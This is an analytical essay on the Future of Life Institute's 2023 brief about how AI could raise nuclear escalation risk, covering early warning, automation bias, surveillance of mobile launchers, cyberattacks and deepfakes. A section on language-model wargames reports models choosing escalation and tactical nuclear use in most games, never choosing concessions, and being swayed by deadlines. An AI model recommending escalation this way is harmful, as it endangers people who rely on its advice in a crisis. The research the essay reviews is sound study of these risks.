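# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 brief on AI and nuclear weapons

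## What the brief is and what it argues

Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2023) is a seven-page policy brief on how artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear war more likely. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published it on 14 November 2023. Chaudhry and Klein address their recommendations to the US federal government. The brief is one of a small set they wrote on AI and other dangerous technologies. *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) came out a month earlier, and *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed in February.

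FLI is an independent nonprofit whose mission, according to its *About us* page, is to steer transformative technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. In March 2023 it released a widely debated open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Since the brief, it has continued to work on AI and nuclear weapons, first with the think tank Strategic Foresight Group on a *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), and then at a February 2026 roundtable with the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation summarised the discussion in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

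### Deterrence, warning and the launch order

Chaudhry and Klein write for people who already know how nuclear deterrence works, and their argument is hard to judge without some of that knowledge. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The RAND Corporation's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of how conflicts escalate, describes deterrence as convincing an adversary that acting would leave it worse off than holding back. Between nuclear powers, the main deterrent is the threat to strike back, which is credible only if enough weapons would survive an attack. Strategists call the ability to strike back after an attack a second-strike capability. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) uses "strategic stability" for a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an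 incentive to strike first. A state that starts to doubt its second-strike capability may gain such an incentive.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems link the warning of an attack to the decision to launch and the launch itself. The United States has perhaps 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025) describes how a warning would move through them. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost instantly and send the data through ground stations to three command centres. Warning teams then assess how confident they are that an attack is under way. If they are confident enough, officers would probably bring the president into an emergency conference within minutes of the launch.

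Ground radars can detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. US warning practice is to compare two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not appear in the other. But a president short of time could order a launch before the radar data arrive.

Only the president may order a US nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority explains that the president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide carries a briefcase of prepared strike options, and the president proves his identity with a code card. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which by Knight-Boyle's account it could send within a minute. Land-based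 missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive it, while submarines need about fifteen. Any two of the five crews responsible for a squadron of fifty silo missiles can fire them even if the other three refuse, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

All of this has to happen quickly. A missile from Russian territory would take around thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps would leave the president less than ten minutes.

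That figure assumes that the president wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land, a practice known as launch on warning (US doctrine also uses "launch under attack"). The US keeps this option mostly because its silos are fixed targets, and missiles still in them when the warheads land could be destroyed. Critics answer that US sensors and operators produced several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it at once. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Waiting is feasible because bombers can take off early in a crisis and missiles aboard submarines might well survive. The ten-minute limit is therefore due partly to policy and only partly to the speed of missiles.

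One more piece of vocabulary is necessary. RAND's researchers, in *Dangerous Thresholds*, define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. It can come about in three ways:

- Deliberate escalation: a state crosses the threshold knowingly, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.
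- Inadvertent escalation: a state acts on purpose but does not see how the other side will take it. United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950 without expecting that China would enter the war in response.
- Accidental escalation: nobody intended the triggering event. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, Britain raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

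The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they are useless when someone does not realise that their action is escalatory. The remedy there is better knowledge of the other side. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and good training. Real cases also mix the types. A leader who orders a launch because of a false report of attack acts deliberately, but the cause looks much more like an accident. This mixed case comes up most often in discussions of AI and early warning.

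### The argument in outline

Chaudhry and Klein do not lay out their case as a formal argument. Put into premises, it runs roughly as follows.

1. AI can affect nuclear decisions by four routes: from inside NC3; through better intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means finding and tracking an adversary's forces; through cyberattacks on arsenals and command systems; and through AI-generated disinformation.
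2. Each route makes leaders more likely to act on an error, out of fear for their own forces, or in haste.
3. Missiles arrive within minutes, so there is little time to discover a mistake and correct it.
4. A person who approves the final decision is unlikely to catch the mistake, because people tend to accept what a machine tells them.
5. The United States should therefore restrict AI in NC3, and should also act on the wider causes of escalation.

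The brief gives the most space to the first route. This route includes errors caused by a scarcity of relevant training data, outputs that nobody could verify in the time available, and "artificial escalation", in which rival states' AI systems react to one another and intensify a conflict.

The third premise applies to less of the brief than it seems to. Chaudhry and Klein cite missile flight times when they discuss NC3 and when they imagine a convincing fake video of an adversary preparing to launch. They do not cite them in the passage on ISR, and could not easily do so. The worry there is that a state which believes its mobile launchers have become visible will build more weapons or use the ones it has before it loses them, and much of that could unfold over years. So the brief contains two arguments, one about mistakes under time pressure and one about a gradual loss of confidence in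 second-strike capability. A ban on AI in American NC3 would bear on the first, but it would not reassure a Chinese or Russian planner worried about American satellites.

The argument is also missing a step between the fourth premise and the conclusion. Chaudhry and Klein note that defence agencies have considered using AI in nuclear decisions to reduce human error, but they never return to the point. Yet the Cold War's false alarms happened without modern AI. Showing that the United States should keep AI out of a given part of NC3 requires some reason to think AI would add more error than it removes. The scarcity of data is a reason to expect AI to err, but the brief does not compare AI with the people and older machines that do the work now.

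### What the brief asks for

The six recommendations, in the brief's order, would have the US government:

1. prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the highest-risk areas of military decision-making, and require meaningful human control at each step of nuclear decisions;
2. write meaningful human control into law for every potentially lethal use of conventional weapons;
3. renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, and expand its crisis hotlines with adversaries;
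4. set an international example in military AI, and support the treaties against the spread and the possession of nuclear weapons;
5. audit, attack-test and stress-test AI systems before buying them for military purposes;
6. fund research on managing the risks of AI in NC3, including how to reduce undue trust in machines and how to verify intelligence.

Chaudhry and Klein make their seventh and broadest demand after the numbered list. They want an auditing and licensing regime for advanced AI in civilian use, which would assess whether a system could spread dangerous misinformation or help in cyberattacks on military command. They argue that rules limited to nuclear systems cannot address disinformation and cyberattacks that begin with commercial products.

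Chaudhry and Klein ask for more than a human in charge of the launch decision. They write that "mere human involvement at the tail-end" of the process is unlikely to prevent escalation. They want people to control each step that leads to the decision, and to understand the criteria by which any AI system in NC3 works. The United States had already promised human involvement at the end of the process. The Congressional Research Service records that the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the country to a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The brief stops short of calling for a complete ban on AI in NC3. Its first recommendation allows for strict limits instead of prohibition, and its sixth looks forward to transparent, well-tested AI systems that would support human decisions.

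### The evidence behind it

The brief's evidence is thin. Its seven footnotes cite ten sources, three of which FLI produced itself: a short film called *Artificial Escalation*, a literature review from July 2023, and the companion brief on cybersecurity. Most of the others are journalism and commentary from BBC News, Cyberscoop, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, War on the Rocks and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Only two look like research in a stricter sense: a 2019 paper by Horowitz and Scharre on autonomy and nuclear stability, and an article in the US Army's *Cyber Defense Review*.

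The brief's footnotes are unevenly distributed. The section on NC3 has five and the section on cyberattack has two. The sections on ISR and disinformation have none, and neither do the recommendations, although the first recommendation appeals to "a growing number of experts". The brief's most consequential empirical claim is that people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system's report of an enemy launch. It attributes this claim to unnamed studies, and the only nearby footnote cites a BBC News article about trust in machines.

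None of this makes the claims false. A seven-page paper for policymakers need not survey the literature, and several of the claims have much better support elsewhere. But Chaudhry and Klein give no probabilities, do not rank the four routes, and report no experiment or historical case of their own. Even a reader who accepts all their claims cannot tell whether AI would raise the risk of nuclear war slightly or enormously, or which recommendations would reduce it most.

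### How it differs from the July primer

The literature review in the footnotes, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), covers many of the same topics as the brief and is easy to confuse with it. The review is a primer that collects other people's analyses and proposals, chiefly those of SIPRI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to a note on its first page, it does not reflect FLI's policy positions. FLI's own 2023 recommendations are in the November brief.

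The primer is in some ways more balanced than the brief. It reports the Nuclear Threat Initiative's finding that most uses of AI in NC3 would have uncertain or destabilising effects, but that a few, especially those that improve communications, might make nuclear war less likely on balance. The brief does not include the second part of this finding.

Chaudhry and Klein kept many of the primer's proposals, including meaningful human control, no first use, hotlines, support for the two treaties and most of the research agenda. They added rules for conventional weapons, military procurement and civilian AI. It is harder to understand why they left out two of the primer's proposals. One is that no launch decision should rest on a single source of information, which directly addresses the fear that leaders will trust a mistaken machine. The other is SIPRI's suggestion that states take their nuclear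 weapons off launch-on-warning alert. This would give leaders more time to check a warning, whether or not AI helped produce it. Since so much of the brief's case depends on how little time a president would have, one would expect this proposal to be near the top of its list.

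## How AI inside nuclear command could cause escalation

Chaudhry and Klein worry that AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) could make errors, reach conclusions that nobody can check in time, and cause artificial escalation. Their arguments vary in quality, and some of the research since 2023 weakens them.

### Errors, and the people who should catch them

Current AI systems learn from examples, and there are almost none of nuclear war. The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and it did so twice in 1945, when no other country had them. Chaudhry and Klein infer from this that AI would make mistakes more often in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) than in most other fields.

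The shortage of training data matters more for some tasks than for others. Software that only has to recognise a missile launch does not need examples of nuclear war, because states test missiles regularly and sensors record the tests. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Judging whether a launch is an attack is much harder because it requires an understanding of the political and military situation, and data for that task are scarce. The argument therefore works well against AI that infers an enemy's intentions or recommends a response, but rather poorly against AI that cleans up sensor data, a distinction the brief does not make.

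Chaudhry and Klein also think people would fail to catch the AI's errors because of "machine bias", usually called automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated identification system, and crews' habit of relying on its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite problem. By that paper's account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew overrode the system and shot the airliner down.

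Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most, so a little knowledge of AI seems to make people easier to sway. These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because switching is sensible when the advice is good.

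Kahn and colleagues measured this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked only at easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, they found that when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

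Most people who received bad advice did not change their answer, which is hard to reconcile with the brief's claim that people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system's report of an attack. But some of them already had the wrong answer, so the share who changed their answer must be higher among people who started out right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That would make distrust of machines a much bigger problem than deference, but the figure is doubtful. Only about half of the trials came with correct advice, so people would have to have rejected it roughly nine times in ten. The count probably includes everyone who was already right and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that they cannot tell distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

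It is unclear how far these findings apply to a nuclear warning. The participants saw the aircraft themselves and committed to an answer before the AI gave its own, but a president could not observe a reported attack directly. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate, and a good warning system would be accurate nearly all the time. On the other hand, Horowitz and Kahn note research in which people grew warier of algorithms as the stakes rose. Defense One (2026), however, describes experiments at the Wharton business school in which users relied on a chatbot's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The safest reading is that some people will sometimes follow a mistaken machine, and that military training may reduce the number.

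### The Chinese ship

An AI error nearly caused a military confrontation in the spring of 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo (CNN's account in Slashdot, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026).

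*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately comment. If the account is right, an AI error in one analyst's work can lead to an armed operation before anyone checks it. However, this happened outside NC3, and nobody was deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Officials also had time to look again and call off the operation.

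CNN's account suggests that the people planning the operation learned only at the end that a chatbot had been involved. Until then they were trusting a colleague's report, so the case is not a clear example of automation bias, and a warning not to trust machines would have done little to help them.

### Conclusions that nobody can check in time

Chaudhry and Klein next argue that researchers can rarely trace how an advanced AI system reached a conclusion, and that missiles fly too fast for anyone to verify the conclusion. Both claims are broadly right, but checking a conclusion does not require tracing the reasoning behind it. An officer who doesn't know how a program works can still check whether a radar has detected the same missile.

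An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 1,000,000. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without one. Over a million periods, one would expect about one real attack and about 100 false alarms. An alarm therefore has only about a 1% chance of being real:

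(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

A further alarm may change this a great deal or not at all, depending on where it comes from.

| What leaders know | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% |
| One alarm, and a second system that reads the same feed and repeats its error | about 1% |
| Two alarms from sensors with some shared faults, so that the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms | about 9% |
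| Two alarms from fully independent sensors | about 99% |
| One alarm, in a crisis in which the chance of attack was already 1 in 1,000 | about 91% |

Adding an AI system that analyzes existing satellite data could make officers more confident without giving them any new information. A different program might correct the first one's mistakes, but not a fault in the sensor. Merging feeds is riskier still, because if commanders saw only the combined assessment, a flaw in one program could undo the US practice of comparing two independent sources. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections that analysts miss.

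The calculation also shows that the shortage of time is only partly an AI problem. Radar confirmation would come about ten minutes after launch. By waiting for it, a president can move from the top row of the table towards the 99% row, but one who launches on warning before it arrives may be acting on the 1%. This would be true whether an AI system or an older machine had raised the alarm.

By the same arithmetic, AI could also make alarms more reliable. If better software cut false alarms from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 without missing more attacks, a single alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real instead of 1%. Agahi writes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. Technical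 failures have caused several false nuclear alarms.

The brief does not answer this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) took the benefits more seriously in its 2021 review, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which is the source of the July primer's point that a few uses might be stabilising. NTI asked nuclear-armed states for open research and for public statements on limits to AI or the role of human operators. Its position distinguishes between uses of AI more carefully than the brief's does, and the numbers above suggest that it is better. An AI system that removes false tracks should not face the same presumption as one that tells a president an attack is under way.

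### Artificial escalation

The most distinctive of the three arguments is about artificial escalation, in which rival AI systems keep intensifying a conflict by responding to each other. Commanders who assume their adversary decides at machine speed start deferring to their own machines to keep up. FLI dramatised this process in its July 2023 film *Artificial Escalation*, which illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how likely it is.

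Whether the loop escalates depends on how forceful each reply is compared with the move it answers. In a simple model, each reply is r times as forceful as the previous move, so n replies multiply the original force by r to the power n. Ten replies multiply it by about 6.2 if r is 1.2, and by about 0.11 if r is 0.8. If one side answers at 1.5 times and the other at 0.6, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.9, and the crisis slowly dies down despite the aggressive side. Feedback between AI systems therefore does not have to escalate, though Chaudhry and Klein assume that it would.

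When r is above 1, machines that reply in seconds leave people less time to step in, although they do not increase r itself. This is the more convincing part of the argument, and it applies even if the adversary has not automated anything, since commanders may defer to AI merely because they suspect that the adversary has. The pressure to defer should be weaker for a state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack, because it gains much less from answering a few minutes sooner than a state that fears losing its whole arsenal.

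### What happens when language models play the game

Whether r would be above 1 is an empirical question, and researchers have tried to answer it by having large language models (LLMs) play out crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames between invented nations in which most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

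Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players declared an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the declared intention, and the options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the player whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

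Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but that is a much lower threshold, which includes alerts and posturing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

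That looks like a loop with r above 1, but r varied between games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty. The deadline effect fits Chaudhry and Klein's worry about time pressure quite well, although Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate it because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

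Other set-ups give very different results. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions about crisis escalation and the spread and control of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model. Payne's results differ partly because his games averaged nearly 16 turns, with a chance to cross the nuclear threshold on each, and the players faced an opponent who hit back. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

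The language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a board-game-like scenario where launching always won and the victim could not retaliate. In the version where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40% of runs. When instructed to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese with the same English prompt. Because one sentence of instructions can change the result this much, the result is weak evidence of a fixed disposition to start nuclear wars.

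The models' behaviour in these games would affect a real nuclear crisis only if a government used such a model for advice, gave it aims and prompts like those in the games, and then followed its advice. Payne's models played only each other. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they caution that a working system with its own instructions and documents might behave differently. The simulations therefore do not show that artificial escalation is likely, but they do give a strong reason not to rely on an LLM for restraint, or even for consistent advice.

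### How far integration has gone

The danger also depends on how much AI NC3 uses. US early-warning systems are already partly automated, with human operators interpreting the output, but more ambitious uses do not seem to be a priority. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, for example on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions.

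This account appears to be incomplete. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo suggested the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas that included nuclear weapons and missile defence. Those uses could range from paperwork to warning of an attack. The Defense Innovation Unit's plans for threat detection also became public after Scharre and Depp made their assessment.

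Intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest, can also affect nuclear decisions. The report on the Chinese ship was intelligence analysis, and in a crisis, a false report of that kind could raise a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. In the illustration above, that increase is enough for a single alarm to make an attack seem about 91% likely.

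## How AI outside nuclear command could cause escalation

A government could keep all AI out of its nuclear command, control, and communications systems and still face the other three dangers in the brief. An adversary's AI might find the government's hidden missiles, help hackers break into its command network, or produce a fake video that its leaders believe.

### Finding hidden missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which crews move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting to make them hard for an attacker to find. Chaudhry and Klein argue that AI-assisted surveillance threatens this protection. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who published an essay on AI and deterrence in 2025, explained how on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Software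 trained on pictures of the launchers could work through the backlog and greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search and bomb. A state that expected this might build more launchers, or fire its missiles in a crisis before it lost them.

The tracking would have to be extremely good. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. At 99%, one launcher would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 37%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9% against each.

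In reality, the launchers' fates would not be independent. If every crew follows the same routine, software that learns the routine may find nearly all of them, and a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the tracking works, in which case each launcher has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and a 20% chance that the defender's deception works, in which case each has a 79% chance. The average is still 95%, but the attack is much more likely to destroy every launcher than it would be if their fates were independent.

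| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, independent | 5 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99%, independent | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 95% on average, with the shared successes and failures above | 5 | 29% | 11% |
| 95% chance of finding every launcher, 5% chance of finding none | 5 | 95% | 95% |

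In this example, correlation makes a perfect strike about fifty times more likely. An attacker still should not be confident, because there is a one-in-five chance of leaving about 21 launchers intact and nobody can test the strike beforehand. The defender also has reason to worry, because doubling the force helps much less when one method can expose most of it. Varying how the crews hide or putting some missiles on submarines would probably help more.

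Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 was the closest thing yet to a real test of hunting mobile missile launchers. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Israel claims to have destroyed 120 mobile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, and the next ones only tens. The military effect was large, but a nuclear power that kept two thirds of its launchers could still retaliate. CSIS credits years of infiltration, smuggled drones and precision strikes, and its explanation does not include AI.

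Analysts disagree about how much AI would add. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber presents a thesis developed with Daryl Press that accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing have undercut the two traditional ways to protect missiles, which are hardening their shelters and hiding them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that finding and destroying a whole arsenal has always cost too much, but that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar satellites and fleets of underwater drones, while its rival's missiles would cost as much as before.

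Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, by contrast, argues that more sensors will not make everything visible. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) describes his two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong or planted, and an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which to ignore. Second, the computing needed to combine more and more reports into one picture can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin replies that the computing limit applies to the hardest cases, and that approximate answers may need far less computing. But an approximate answer is not much use for a disarming strike, because finding 95 of 100 launchers still leaves five.

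The side hiding its launchers can also respond, often cheaply. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and trucks that drive faster. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that scholars vastly underestimate how hard tracking is because they assume that states operate their launchers badly. Pimpale's cost argument is weakest here, since netting and dummy launchers are cheap even without AI.

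Submarines seem even safer. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that AI can improve passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, but only gradually. Sanchez also examined quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new technology to protect these submarines more than it threatens them, partly because a navy can install sensors more easily near home than in distant waters. These limits on detection protect China's submarines less. They are much noisier than American ones, and CSIS thinks that in a crisis US and allied forces would probably confine them to waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

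Leaders may act on their fears even if the sceptics are right about the technology. Chaudhry and Klein warn about imagined advances as well as actual ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War. Americans' belief in these nonexistent Soviet leads contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI is even easier to misjudge than bombers. Other states can see a new network of satellites or ocean sensors, but Winter-Levy points out that they may not notice better software running on data a rival already collects. Exaggerated claims also circulate. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly with state approval, have claimed that one system reduces enemy submarines' survivability to 5%, which is hard to reconcile with Sanchez's findings.

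Chinese experts already take the threat to their own forces seriously. A Jamestown Foundation survey of their writing found some who expect American use of AI to drive China to make its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Others doubt that drones could find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. China is adding 350 launchers to its land-based force, according to Federation of American Scientists research cited in Arms Control Today. CSIS lists motives for that expansion ranging from great-power status to nuclear superiority, and the new launchers are silos, which are visible in commercial satellite images, so it would be a mistake to attribute the expansion to AI.

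China's silos suggest how a state that slowly loses confidence in its missiles' survival could end up with dangerously little time to decide whether to launch. CSIS expects none of the silos to survive an accurate American strike today, so China could rely on them only by launching before the warheads landed. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Pentagon assessment that China is building the sensors needed to do this. A state that fears for its missiles may therefore move towards launch on warning, where a false alarm does the most harm. It may also automate more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

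### Breaking into command systems

A cyberattack could cause escalation even if it disables nothing, because a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing to block its retaliation. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, argue that AI-enabled attacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that a state would struggle to detect them, identify the attacker and issue a warning in time. They think this could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, particularly in a state that launches on warning. The United States has given its adversaries some reason for suspicion through its "left of launch" policy, which The New Republic describes as stopping missiles before they take off, by cyberattack and sabotage as well as by air and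 missile strikes.

The brief's 2023 claim that AI had rapidly expanded hackers' abilities was partly a forecast, and it has held up well. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Pimpale writes that Mythos showed that AI can find software flaws, which could help an attacker confuse or delay an early-warning system, though probably not take one over.

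Nuclear command networks are harder targets than most. Winter-Levy expects states to protect them with redundant networks, varied software and AI defences. An intruder would probably need lasting access, which risks discovery, and could not test an attack on the real system. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. These are good reasons for a government not to launch a first strike that depends on a cyberattack. But they would be less reassuring to a government that had just discovered an intrusion, since even a clumsy attempt might frighten it as much as a skilful one.

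Old or isolated equipment provides partial protection. Analog systems have little software to attack, and isolated networks can't be reached directly from the internet. Neither helps much against a compromised supplier or insider, or against false information that arrives through a legitimate channel. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) cite Stuxnet, an attack that reached an isolated Iranian nuclear centrifuge in 2010. They also expect that replacing analog equipment with newer systems will introduce new weaknesses.

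Chaudhry and Klein also fear that AI will help attackers deceive or blackmail people in nuclear command, though they cite no case. Only the president can order an American launch, but an attacker who fooled one officer might gain access to a network or plant a false report. The Chinese ship incident makes such a report easy to imagine, although nobody planted the false report in that case.

Data poisoning, or tampering with the data behind an AI system to change its behaviour, becomes a danger to NC3 only if a state puts AI there. It weakens one of the better arguments for doing so, which is that missile tests supply plenty of examples for software that recognises launches. The adversary conducts many of those tests, and Winter-Levy suggests that rivals could manipulate theirs to mislead American missile-defence software. Early-warning software trained on the same tests might have the same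 weakness. Wehsener and colleagues warn that poisoned data could lead to paralysis or inadvertent escalation. Players in their tabletop exercise trusted human sources more than machines, which might limit the damage from a poisoned system but could also lead them to ignore one that works properly.

### Fake videos in a crisis

Chaudhry and Klein imagine a fake so convincing that leaders, with missiles only minutes away, respond with nuclear weapons before anyone can check it. The timing in this scenario doesn't quite work. If a video showed an adversary preparing to launch, no missile would have begun its thirty-minute flight, so leaders should have some time to examine the video. If it claimed that missiles were already in the air, US infrared satellites would show no launch, and the president would have to believe the video over sensors built to detect launches.

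A state with good early warning seems very unlikely to launch nuclear weapons because of a video alone. States with fewer sensors have less to check a video against. China, for example, has only three early-warning satellites in orbit, according to CSIS. Even so, such a state's leaders would need a reason to launch immediately instead of waiting for other signs of an attack.

A fake could do more harm if combined with a sensor fault. As the earlier illustration showed, leaders who already have reason to expect an attack will find a single alarm much more convincing. A fake could give them that reason, making them more likely to believe a false alarm. The two are unlikely to coincide by chance, but an attacker might arrange both.

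Chinese experts in the Jamestown Foundation's survey worry that someone could leak fake recordings of senior leaders to another country's intelligence service. A president would find it harder to dismiss a recording that his own analysts had judged authentic than a clip from social media.

Most fakes will influence a crisis less directly, by angering the public or persuading politicians that the other side has done something worse than it has. AI Frontiers reports that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. It gives no example of a fake changing a military decision.

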